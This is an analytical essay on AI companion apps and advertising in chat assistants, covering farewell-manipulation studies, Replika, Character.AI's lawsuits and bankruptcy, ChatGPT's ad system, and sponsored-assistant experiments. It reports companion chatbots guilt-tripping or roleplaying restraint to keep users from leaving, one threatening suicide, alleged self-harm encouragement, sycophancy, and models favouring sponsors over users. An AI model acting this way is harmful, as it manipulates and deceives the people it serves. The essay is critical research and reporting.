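The average for the first five apps is 37.4 percent. The paper's abstract gives this figure for all 1,200 farewells, but the average falls to 31 percent when Flourish is included. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth suggested that the companion would suffer. In 13 percent, the companion wrote as if it could stop the user from leaving, for example by grabbing their arm.

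Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, sold no paid extras at the time. It produced none of these replies in the audit, which De Freitas and colleagues take as a sign that an app's behaviour depends on what its makers want from it. That is plausible, but it rests on one app, and Chai, which carries advertisements, had less than a quarter of PolyBuzz's rate. The audit also can't show that anyone intended the replies. A model trained on a lot of romantic fiction may act like a clingy partner without being instructed to keep users online.

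To test whether manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people talking, researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could then leave or carry on. Those who got the polite goodbye stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four manipulative replies also prolonged the chat, but by less.

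The paper's headline result is that manipulation raised engagement "up to 14×". This can only refer to the number of messages, although the published averages give a ratio of nearly 16 for that measure. Time spent rose about sixfold, and the most effective reply added 82 seconds. The experiment did not test whether anyone came back the next day.

The teaser kept participants talking by making them curious. Enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after all five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that many wrote a quick protest. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75 percent of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. Some reassured the chatbot as they left. A company that measures engagement by counting messages would include these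 protests and goodbyes.

In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The exchange with the grabbed arm scored 74 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral goodbye and 43 for the teaser. Participants saw the teaser as more manipulative than the neutral reply but didn't hold it against the company. Competition may therefore get rid of the crude tactics but leave the teaser, which works best.

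The teaser also worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a fifteen-minute one. It evidently doesn't need an emotional bond, so there is no obvious reason it would work only in companion apps.

### Closing questions, notifications, memory and paywalls

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had begun a romance with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. Six of the relationships had ended, and one other participant had tried to leave an app but gone back because its animated characters seemed so alive. Six participants had formed their relationships with general assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, so these too can come to provide companionship.

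Participants described companions that ended each turn with a question. After one man had talked about feeling low and felt better, his companion asked him to describe the better feeling and offered to sweet-talk him for a while. Asking a question can be polite or a good way to find out what someone needs, but when every message ends with one, the user always has to be the one to end the conversation.

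Notifications reach people who have already left the conversation. When one woman went to visit her boyfriend, her AI companion messaged her phone to ask where she was and why she was with a person "and not me right now". A reminder the user asked for is different, because the user decided to return.

Memory is the most useful of these features and probably the hardest to give up. One participant felt her companion truly cared because it brought up small details she had mentioned days earlier. Another grew fonder of hers as it adapted to her, and when she logged back in years after leaving, it told her it had missed her. Memory saves people from explaining themselves again, but it also makes a rival product feel unfamiliar, even a better one.

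Some companies charge for the relationship itself. One participant's app gave her a limited number of free messages a day. When she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would block her, and winning him back used up the allowance, so she had to pay for more. The company earns more when these arguments happen, so it has little reason to stop them, though this doesn't prove that anyone designed them to sell messages. Another participant, who is autistic, thought the $40 he paid was worth it because his companion seemed to understand his family troubles.

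In the most disturbing case, a woman told her Character.AI companion that she wanted to break up, and it threatened to kill itself. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill figure from a book, so the threat may have come from the character's description rather than an effort to retain customers. The company could still have barred every character from making such threats.

The group was small, and Chen and Hiniker recruited some participants because they had posted publicly about their relationships. The interviews show that these experiences happen and what they feel like, but not how common they are. The recommendations are modest. Companions should accept a breakup gracefully, let the user set the level of intimacy and stop ending every turn with a question.

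### Replika and the ban on adult content

Replika grew out of a chatbot that Eugenia Kuyda, a Russian-born entrepreneur, made as a memorial to a friend who died in 2015. She built it from the friend's text messages. In 2017 her company released Replika, an app that let anyone create an AI friend.

By 2020, Replika was using OpenAI's language model. Replika's former head of AI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users had fallen in love with their companions and that sexually charged conversations were common. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety or suicidal feelings. The app still offered friendship, but its maker now charged for the part that some users found hardest to do without.

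OpenAI's staff argued about whether to keep supplying the model. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how it answered questions about eating disorders and suicide, and found that it sometimes gave detailed and disturbing guidance. Some colleagues replied that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

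Replika removed erotic role play from its app in 2023, and De Freitas and colleagues note that users reacted with something like grief. A company that has encouraged users to become attached to a chatbot can therefore also harm them by removing features they were attached to.

In October 2025, OpenAI said that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. It planned to ask a new council of outside experts how this might affect users' well-being, though it had already announced the change. By September 2026, OpenAI had postponed the feature several times and had not set a new launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper column.

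The restriction has stayed in place after OpenAI said it wanted to lift it. The launch depended on checking users' ages reliably, and the project ran into difficulties. This is weak evidence that a written policy can withstand commercial pressure, because OpenAI had already decided to give the policy up.

In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 that is not allowed to suggest it has personal feelings for them. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, calls the launch an admission that the company can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults. The launch shows that OpenAI can separate expressions of affection from the rest of the product, which weakens any claim that a useful assistant has to act fond of its users. It doesn't show that adults should have the same version, since societies let adults choose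 many things that they keep from children.

### Character.AI and its young users

Former Google researchers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas of the farewell study) founded Character.AI, where people talk to characters that other users have made. Futurism reported that the company later gave up trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) and adopted what it called an "AI entertainment vision".

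Karandeep Anand, a later chief executive of Character.AI, said that it had more than 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day there, and that annual revenue was running at just over $30 million. *一家AI明星公司申请破产* (刘, 2026), an account of the bankruptcy from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports these figures. The revenue works out to roughly 12 cents per user per month.

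Character.AI was popular with children from the start and claimed to be safe for users aged 13 and over. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, took his own life after months of intimate conversations with its characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that Garcia argued the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and that the platform caused his death. Harrison Dupré's publication also found characters on the site that romanticised suicide while their profiles advertised skill in preventing it.

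More families sued, and Character.AI eventually stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with characters. Kentucky's attorney general filed another suit in January 2026. Passages of the complaint that became public in October allege that in 2025 the chatbots encouraged users, some of them children, to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce this behaviour in the current app.

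The limit on minors was a sacrifice, because it took the main product away from some of the company's most enthusiastic users. But the company had told parents that the service was safe for teenagers, and it corrected the problem only after a boy had died and his mother had sued.

### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, days after the Kentucky allegations became public. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" without saying which mattered most, so it is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed.

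Its court papers are more informative. In an application that Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes, the company put its high costs first, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Bot Mutiny also passes on figures that the news site 404 Media took from a declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams:

- The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing for its AI in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025.
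- Revenue from all sources, including advertisements, peaked at $5.3 million a month.
- From January to August 2026, computing cost $56.1 million and employees' pay and benefits $19.7 million.
- In August 2026, the company was losing between $8 million and $9 million a month.

Character.ai's 2026 computing bill comes to about $7 million a month. That is more than the company's revenue in its best month, before salaries and legal fees. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company told the court that legal costs contributed to its financial problems, but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

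So the main cause was that the service cost far more to run than it earned. The safety problems made matters worse, though it is unclear from these figures by how much. Besides the legal fees, the company may have lost subscribers and advertising revenue because of the limit on minors, and some employees left because they doubted it would survive.

The bankruptcy also complicates the idea that companies hold users' attention because it is profitable. Those 75 minutes a day used computing power, and most users paid nothing. Character.AI had held people's attention for years before it found much of a way to make money from it. As the losses continued, it introduced advertisements in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, and replaced its own models with cheaper ones released by other developers.

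On 2 December Character.ai named a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid was worth more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) put the cash portion at $24.7 million. A court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and state regulators were resisting it.

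The buyer would receive users' chat histories along with the platform, but not the accounts or data of anyone under 18. Character.AI insists that this is not a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep the service running and users will want their old conversations. That is a reasonable distinction, and many users would be upset to lose their characters. But a different company will hold what users confided to Character.AI, and because the business it has taken on loses money, it has every reason to look for new sources of revenue.

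### "Healthy engagement" and the state lawsuits

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals. She also repeated the company's argument that return visits show the product is useful.

There are good reasons to track return visits. People go back to a good dictionary or a good doctor, and a company that ignored return visits could miss that its product was failing. Companionship can also be a good reason to return, and an adult who enjoys an hour's conversation with a chatbot in the evening doesn't need to justify it. De Freitas and colleagues, who are not defenders of the industry, cite their own earlier finding that AI companions relieve loneliness, largely because users feel heard.

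The word "healthy" marks the right distinction, between a useful answer and a teasing goodbye, but a count of visits can't measure it.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states coordinated the suits, which share large identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. The argument closely follows earlier claims against social media companies, including those that Meta settled with the states in August.

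These are allegations. Wong gave OpenAI's public position on engagement, which the company took before the states sued. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update of April 2025 over the objections of its own expert testers, which supports the claim that it favoured engagement. But it withdrew the update within days, which a company set on making people dependent would probably not have done. The states will find it easier to show that flattery increased use than to show that OpenAI flattered people for that purpose.

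### Telling useful returns from induced ones

In autumn 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at MIT studied how ChatGPT affects its users emotionally. A new voice mode that sighed and paused for breath had prompted the work. Outside testers had thanked it more often than the text version, and some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long trial in which 981 people used the chatbot daily.

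Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, to the researchers' surprise, ChatGPT's voice made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their conversations also had more emotional content, sometimes including pet names.

This doesn't prove that heavy use does harm, because participants chose how long to spend on ChatGPT, and lonely or unhappy people may have chosen to spend longer. But it does rule out the simple interpretation of the usage figures, that the product helps its heaviest users most. Even if those users are doing badly for other reasons, the company should know that before it tries to create more heavy users.

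The most direct way to test a feature is to remove it for some users. Suppose a company removes closing questions for 100,000 randomly chosen people and keeps them for another 100,000. The following week, 57 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second return. The company also asks both groups whether they got what they came for. If 70 percent of each group say yes, the questions brought back 3,000 extra people with no detectable benefit to users, and those returns can fairly be called induced. If the share saying yes is 70 percent with the questions but only 66 percent without them, the questions were helping.

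The Jessie experiments took this form and used enjoyment as the measure of benefit. When De Freitas and colleagues retested the teaser with 1,160 people, the teaser group again sent far more messages than the group that got a polite goodbye. Yet after a 15-minute chat, the two groups expected almost the same enjoyment from continuing, 57 and 58 out of 100.

Averages over all users can hide serious harm to a few. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Even a large change in their well-being would hardly move the average, so the company would have to study its heaviest users separately. It could, for example, offer a random half of them a daily limit and compare the two halves after a month. The extra use had been doing harm if those with the limit slept better and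 saw more of their friends, and some good if they were lonelier. This would answer the question of cause that the trial with MIT left open.

A visit that starts because someone has a question is better evidence that a chatbot is useful than a visit prompted by a notification. Messages sent after a user says goodbye should not count towards any target.

Users' opinions are necessary but not sufficient for judging a product's value, especially with companions. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants asked her AI boyfriend whether he would find her if he came into the real world. When he said yes, she concluded that he probably really loved her. She would presumably rate the app highly. The maker of a homework assistant can check whether pupils have learned algebra, but a companion has no such task, so the best evidence of its value is how users' lives go when they aren't talking to it.

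That evidence is mixed. Chen and Hiniker cite the finding that companions relieve loneliness, but also a randomised trial in which, for some groups, investing in an AI companion took time and energy away from relationships with other people. Both findings can be true, since the same app could comfort a housebound widower and keep a shy student in his room. A company that already runs A/B tests could find out which users the app helps and which it draws away from other people. It would also have to decide in advance to drop any feature that raises return visits and improves nothing else, because that decision will be hard to make once visits have gone up.

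## Conversations with assistants as a basis for advertising

Suppose a woman asks a chat assistant which running shoes suit flat feet, and an advertisement for a sports shop appears below the answer. If everyone who asks about shoes sees it, it works much like a poster at a running track. The advertisement is more personal if the software picked that shop because she mentioned last month that she was training for a marathon. If the shop has paid to make the assistant recommend its brand, the answer may look like honest advice, with no visible advertisement.

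Showing advertisements beside an assistant's answers, using conversations to choose those advertisements, and letting money affect the answers need different safeguards, though people often argue about them as if they were one practice. A clear label addresses the first fairly well, but it doesn't limit how much of a user's chat history the company uses to choose the advertisement. Separating the advertisement from the answer on the screen doesn't tell the user whether money affected the answer. A company can also adopt one practice without the others, as Meta did when it began using chats to choose advertisements shown elsewhere in its apps.

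### Meta AI and the regional split

Meta AI is the assistant built into Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with the assistant, typed or spoken, to personalise the posts and advertisements they see. Someone who chats about hiking might later see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or advertisements for boots. Meta already used likes and follows this way, and it presented chats as another such signal.

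Likes and chats are somewhat different signals, because people click "like" partly so that others will see it but ask an assistant about something because they want help. Meta announced the change more than two months ahead and notified its users, so it was far more open than Twitter had been about its use of phone numbers collected for security. But users could not opt out, although they could adjust their general advertising preferences or stop talking to the assistant.

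Meta said it would not use conversations about religious views, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people advertisements. This list closely follows Article 9 of the GDPR, which gives these kinds of data special protection. It leaves out many other things people would hesitate to tell a salesperson, such as a divorce, a gambling debt or the loss of a job.

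At launch the change did not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. All three have privacy laws that make it risky to use conversations for advertising without consent. In 2023 the EU's highest court rejected Meta's main arguments for personalising advertisements without consent, and the UK has kept its own version of the GDPR. In November 2024 South Korea's data protection regulator fined Meta about 21.6 billion won (roughly $15 million) for collecting sensitive information about users, such as their religion and political views, and letting advertisers use it.

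Meta used people's chats for advertising from December in Ohio but not in Ireland, although the company, the assistant and the commercial motive were the same in both places. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the subject offers. Meta's good intentions can't explain the difference, since they were presumably the same toward both groups. The comparison is weaker evidence that the law will stop the practice permanently. Meta AI reached most of Europe long after it reached the United States, so a legal barrier may only delay a product until the company finds a version that regulators will accept.

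These laws also don't rule out advertising in assistants. OpenAI launched advertisements in ChatGPT in the UK and South Korea in August 2026, and *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced their arrival in 31 European countries later that month. But OpenAI says that whether its system may look beyond the current conversation depends on the user's country and settings. The user's location seems to affect what a company does with old conversations much more than whether it shows advertisements at all.

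### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

OpenAI published its plans in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* on 16 January 2026. It would first show advertisements to logged-in American adults who used the free version or Go, an $8-a-month subscription. The advertisements would appear at the bottom of an answer when a sponsored product was relevant to the current conversation.

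When the test began on 9 February, OpenAI explained that the software was also taking account of people's past chats and their responses to earlier advertisements. The January post, published 24 days earlier, had described the use of only one conversation, though it had hinted at this wider use by promising that users could turn personalisation off.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises OpenAI's later technical account. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to find advertisements that might match. A language model trained for the purpose reads the chat and suggests candidates. Other checks test whether each candidate is eligible, relevant and likely to interest the user, and apply the advertiser's budget and OpenAI's rules. An auction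 then decides which advertisement appears and what it costs. A final check can block the advertisement if it seems inappropriate or arrives too late.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a help page for advertisers, describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". The page doesn't give the formula, but such auctions usually multiply each bid by a relevance score. Suppose a large sports chain bids $5 a click and scores 0.3 for the question about flat feet, while a specialist shoe shop bids $3 and scores 0.8. The specialist wins by 2.4 to 1.5. It pays only what it needs to match the chain, 1.5 divided by 0.8, or about $1.88 a click.

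This is better for the user than selling the space to the highest bidder, since a rich advertiser can't easily buy its way into conversations where nobody wants its product. But it also rewards OpenAI for knowing more about the user. If 10 of every 1,000 people who see the specialist's advertisement click on it, OpenAI earns $18.80. If old chats help it find people who are twice as likely to click, it earns $37.60 from the same number of views. A team that tests advertisements with and without the chat history, and keeps the more profitable version, will end up using the history even if no one on the team wants to pry.

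The business grew well beyond the January plan within the year. In May, OpenAI let American businesses buy advertisements themselves, and Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'* noted that advertisers could now reach people who were not logged in. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers since the launch. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported 83 countries, and 20,000 advertisers in late August.

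Advertisements also spread to new places in the product. In early October, OpenAI announced a test of visual advertisements that would appear while ChatGPT is making an image. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) describes this as advertising during the processing time between prompts. The placement is clever because people are already waiting and the advertisement displaces nothing. But OpenAI would then earn money from the wait, so it would have slightly less reason to make image generation faster.

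### The five principles after eleven months

The January post listed five principles. The table shows how each had fared by December 2026.

| Principle | What OpenAI promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mission alignment | Advertising always supports the company's mission and wider access to AI | Impossible to check from outside |
| Answer independence | Advertisements do not influence answers, and are always separate and labelled | Labels kept; influence impossible to check from outside |
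| Conversation privacy | Advertisers do not see conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI never sells them user data | Kept, as far as is publicly known |
| Choice and control | Users can turn off personalisation, clear their advertising data and always find a way to avoid advertisements | Kept |
| Long-term value | OpenAI does not optimise for time spent, and puts trust and user experience before revenue | Impossible to check from outside |

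No one has publicly shown that OpenAI has broken any of its five advertising principles, but it could break two of them and half of a third without any user noticing.

The principle of choice and control has held up best. The Plus and Pro subscriptions have remained free of advertisements, and in February OpenAI let free users avoid them by accepting fewer messages a day. But users who turn off personalisation still see advertisements based on the current conversation, and Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month, also see advertisements.

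The principle of long-term value is the hardest to reconcile with events. When OpenAI went over its principles again in February, it wrote about making advertisements more relevant under that heading and did not repeat the sentences about time spent and revenue, though this does not necessarily mean it had withdrawn them. At the end of August, the company wrote that protecting people's trust in ChatGPT "remains our North Star". In December, Brockman's memo to staff called time-discounted revenue the North Star. The two do not strictly contradict each other, because the August post was about the advertising platform and the memo was about the whole company, but an employee who had to choose between trust and revenue would probably follow the memo.

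The narrower conditions in the January plan did change. They covered who would see advertisements, what information would be used to select them and which subjects they would avoid. OpenAI had presented these conditions as a starting point, so changing them broke no promise. But the plan had sounded modest because of them. A reader who remembered the principles but forgot the words "to start" would have a rather outdated idea of the product by the end of the year.

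### Can an advertiser influence the answer?

OpenAI's strongest evidence for answer independence is that the services, models and code that choose advertisements are separate from those that write answers. A failure in the advertising software therefore does not delay the answer. The separation also makes it hard for a particular sponsor to affect a particular answer by accident. One of the company's models writes a neutral introduction to each advertisement, but it is not the model that answers the question.

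The separation does not cover training and launch decisions, where pressure can change a model without anyone writing an instruction, as the GPT-4o update showed. Suppose OpenAI compares two candidate versions of ChatGPT, and one tends to steer chats about back pain towards mattresses. Users rate the two equally, but that version creates more conversations in which an advertiser would like to appear. If the company counts advertising revenue when it chooses between them, the answers will drift towards shopping even though no advertiser has influenced them directly.

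Choosing a model this way would break OpenAI's promise to optimise answers for what is most helpful. There is no public evidence that the company has done it, but the promise would be easier to believe if OpenAI also stated that the teams who choose models never see how much advertising revenue each candidate brings in. An auditor could check that rule. The broader claim that "ads do not influence answers" is harder to check because it covers so many possible routes of influence.

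Sponsored Agents are a more visible complication. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test in which people who click on an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business, for example to ask about a product's specifications or compare two models. A Korean news report, *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026), adds that OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chat. Only some American advertisers were taking part.

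A Sponsored Agent openly works for the sponsor, and OpenAI had described something like it in January, so it is not a hidden change of purpose. A person who wants to know whether a tent fits in a rucksack may find it useful. But people have learned to trust a chat inside ChatGPT as advice, and a chat with a Sponsored Agent looks much the same. OpenAI forbids advertisements that imitate ChatGPT closely enough to fool people, but because the agent chats in the same app, users depend heavily on the label to tell it from ChatGPT.

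The wording of the privacy principle also matters more here. OpenAI promises to keep "your conversations with ChatGPT" private from advertisers, but a conversation with a mattress company's agent is arguably not a conversation with ChatGPT. A customer who describes her back pain to that agent in detail may wrongly assume that the promise covers what she says.

### Sensitive conversations

In January, OpenAI said that advertisements would not be eligible to appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health or politics during the test. The rule had become longer and more complicated by November. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), as updated on 20 November, bars advertisements from conversations about a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend. It also bars them from conversations involving grief, loneliness, relationship distress, serious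 financial hardship, urgent legal trouble or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

In some ways this is an improvement. Meta's list of topics would not obviously have covered loneliness or debt, and few companies prohibit advertising to people who are too attached to their product. But under the November policy, a passing reference to a sensitive subject does not necessarily make a conversation ineligible. The system considers whether the subject is central and whether the user has disclosed a sensitive personal situation, so it now judges health conversations by how personal and serious they are instead of applying a general rule.

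OpenAI has also widened the range of advertisers it accepts. Approved American businesses can now advertise hospitals, medical tests, health insurance, dental services and supplements, as well as personal loans, credit cards and mortgages. Licensed American lawyers can advertise help with immigration and personal injury cases. OpenAI still bans ads for debt settlement services, diet pills and products that exploit people's insecurities about their bodies.

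These lists conflict. The person most likely to want a personal injury lawyer has recently been injured, and many people who want a personal loan are short of money. The policy allows a loan advertisement when someone is calmly comparing loans and forbids it when someone is desperate for one. That is the right distinction, but both people may type nearly the same words, and the advertiser would often pay more to reach the desperate one.

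The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* asks how a language model can tell which topics are sensitive among the billions of highly personal questions people ask. A model probably can most of the time, but there are so many conversations that even a low error rate would produce many mistakes. If 10 million conversations a day should be free of advertisements and the software recognises 99 percent of them, it will still miss 100,000 every day. OpenAI accepts that no review system is perfect, and says it investigates mistakes and can pause an advertisement while it does so.

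A rule about where an advertisement may appear is also different from a rule about which conversations may be used to choose it. Meta's exclusions limit the topics it uses to show advertisements, while OpenAI's placement policy is mainly about the conversation on the screen. In the earlier example of the man with chest pain, the antacid advertisement appeared below a pasta recipe, which is not a sensitive context. To protect him, a company needs to keep the advertisement out of his earlier conversation about chest pain and also avoid using that conversation to choose advertisements shown elsewhere.

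The wider audience also makes the original age safeguard harder to apply. OpenAI does not show advertisements in accounts that it identifies as belonging to under-18s, based on account information and, where available, a prediction of the user's age. It has no account information for people who aren't logged in.

### What flows to advertisers, and what flows back

In February, OpenAI told users that advertisers would receive only totals, such as how many people had viewed or clicked on an advertisement. The help page for advertisers still lists such totals and adds conversions, which are purchases or other actions an advertiser wants people to take.

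Counting conversions requires connecting a click in ChatGPT with what happens later on another website. OpenAI offers a Pixel, which is code that the advertiser puts on its site, and a Conversions API, through which the advertiser's computers send the information directly. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists partners that make it easier to send data from an advertiser's existing systems. DV Rockerbox, a separate partner that works out which advertisements led to which sales, reported that each new customer it credited to ChatGPT cost WeightWatchers 15.3 percent less than the company's benchmark for paid search.

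OpenAI's promise that advertisers will not see users' chats covers information leaving the company. The Pixel and the Conversions API send information to OpenAI, so they don't break that promise. But in Nissenbaum's terms they create a new flow, in which the shop is the sender, OpenAI is the recipient and a purchase is the information. A user who has read all five principles could still be surprised that OpenAI can find out what she bought after she left the chat.

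OpenAI has also added custom audiences, which in online advertising usually means matching a business's customer list against the platform's own users, as Twitter did. This is not deceptive if the company tells people about it, and it does not reveal anyone's chats. However, it conflicts somewhat with OpenAI's assurance in February that it was building guardrails against narrow targeting. The extent of the conflict depends on how small an audience the company will accept.

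### Hitzig's reasons for resigning

Zoë Hitzig, an economist and poet, was a researcher at OpenAI for two years and resigned on the day the advertising test began. She explained why in a New York Times essay that week. Her argument is more careful than the headlines about it suggested.

- Advertising is not wrong in itself. AI is expensive to run, and advertisements can be an important source of income.
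- People have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, their relationships and their beliefs about God, partly because they thought they were talking to something with no agenda of its own. The result is a record of private thoughts unlike any that came before it.
- Advertising based on such a record could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to understand, let alone prevent.
- OpenAI will probably follow its principles in the first version. But it is building a business that gives it strong reasons to override them later.
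- Facebook shows how this happens. It once promised users control of their data and a vote on changes to its policies, and those promises wore away.

The second premise seems right, and it explains why a promise made in 2026 can't fully settle the matter. Much of the information ChatGPT has stored about its long-standing users comes from years when it carried no advertisements, so those users could not have considered advertising when they decided what to type.

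The third premise is the most speculative. Advertisers have had detailed information about people for 20 years, and their ability to manipulate anyone has often turned out to be weaker than they claimed. But an assistant can also reply, and the farewell experiments on companion apps showed how one well-chosen sentence can keep people in a conversation they have decided to leave. Even before there is proof of harm, it is reasonable to worry about combining that ability with a record of someone's fears.

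Hitzig's example of Facebook illustrates the fourth premise well. In 2009 Facebook began letting users vote on changes to its policies and promised to follow the result if at least 30 percent of them took part. In 2012 it proposed to abolish the votes. About 670,000 people voted, and nearly nine in ten opposed the proposal, but turnout was well under 1 percent, so the company went ahead. Facebook kept its promise, but the promise was worthless because no vote was likely to reach the threshold.

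Events since February partly support the fourth premise. OpenAI quickly loosened its conditions in the direction Hitzig expected. Its principles are still in place, but she had not predicted that they would fall within a year. The strongest reply to her is that OpenAI depends on trust far more than Facebook did, because people who suspect an assistant of working for someone else can switch to another, and some competitors have pledged to carry no advertising. The risk of losing users does constrain OpenAI, but only when users can detect the changes it makes.

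Hitzig also rejects the idea that a company must choose between advertising and an assistant that only rich people can afford. She proposes three alternatives. Businesses that use AI to do valuable work on a large scale could pay a surcharge that funds free access for everyone else, much as American telephone companies pay into a fund that supports service in poor and rural areas. A company that uses advertising could submit to an independent body with binding power over how it uses personal data. Or a company could put users' data under the control of a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in the users' interests, as the Swiss cooperative MIDATA does for health data.

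Of the three proposals, only the surcharge is meant to reduce the motive rather than restrain it. It is also the hardest to introduce, because a company that charged its business customers extra would lose some of them to rivals that didn't. It would probably need a law that applied to every provider.

### Does advertising pay for free access?

OpenAI's case for advertising starts from the fact that most people will not pay for an assistant. If the best AI is available only by subscription, it will widen the gap between those who can afford it and those who can't. Fidji Simo, who wrote the January post, argued that advertisements would let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits or without paying. This argument is serious because a free assistant that explains a tenancy agreement is worth more to someone who can't afford a lawyer than to someone who can. Seeing an advertisement for a meal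 kit seems a minor drawback by comparison.

Advertising helps pay for free access to ChatGPT but is still far from covering its cost. On 31 August, OpenAI announced that advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is about a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users, and about a quarter of the $4 billion that Sevilla and colleagues estimated OpenAI spent on serving free users in 2025.

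Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims for $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. The 2030 goal is 25 times the estimated cost of free users in 2025. Free use will certainly grow, and the cost of each answer may too, but it is hard to see a business of that size as just a way to fund the free version. If OpenAI gets near the 2030 goal, advertising will have become one of ChatGPT's main purposes, at least in terms of how much the company would lose by handling it badly.

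The nearer goal is already creating pressure. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told MediaPost in *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) that the growth was amazingly fast but that OpenAI would find it "all but impossible" to reach $2.5 billion in 2026. ChatGPT also has unsold ad space. According to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*, OpenAI has signed deals with two companies whose software advertisers use to buy space on many websites.

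A company that is behind its target can find more advertisers, show more advertisements or make each one more effective. OpenAI has been doing all three. Making advertisements more effective puts the most strain on the boundary around conversations, because the surest way to do it is to know more about the people who see them.

### Experiments with sponsored assistants

To test what happens when an assistant favours a sponsor, researchers have given models instructions or material that would lead them to promote a product. These experiments can show whether a model would resist a company's request to promote something, and whether users would notice the promotion. They did not test the live system in ChatGPT, so a bad result does not show that advertisers can pay to influence OpenAI's answers.

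Wu and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between a user's interests and those of the company that runs the assistant. In one test, the model acts as a travel assistant for a user who wants a flight, and its instructions favour certain airlines. A sponsored flight costs much more than an equally good unsponsored one. Most of the models tested put the sponsor first in at least some situations, though the models differed a great deal.

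This suggests that the ordinary training that makes a model helpful does little to prevent commercial steering. That is unsurprising, because developers also train models to follow the instructions of the businesses that deploy them, and a shop's assistant that refused to mention the shop's products would be useless. The steering becomes harmful when users don't know which business the assistant is working for.

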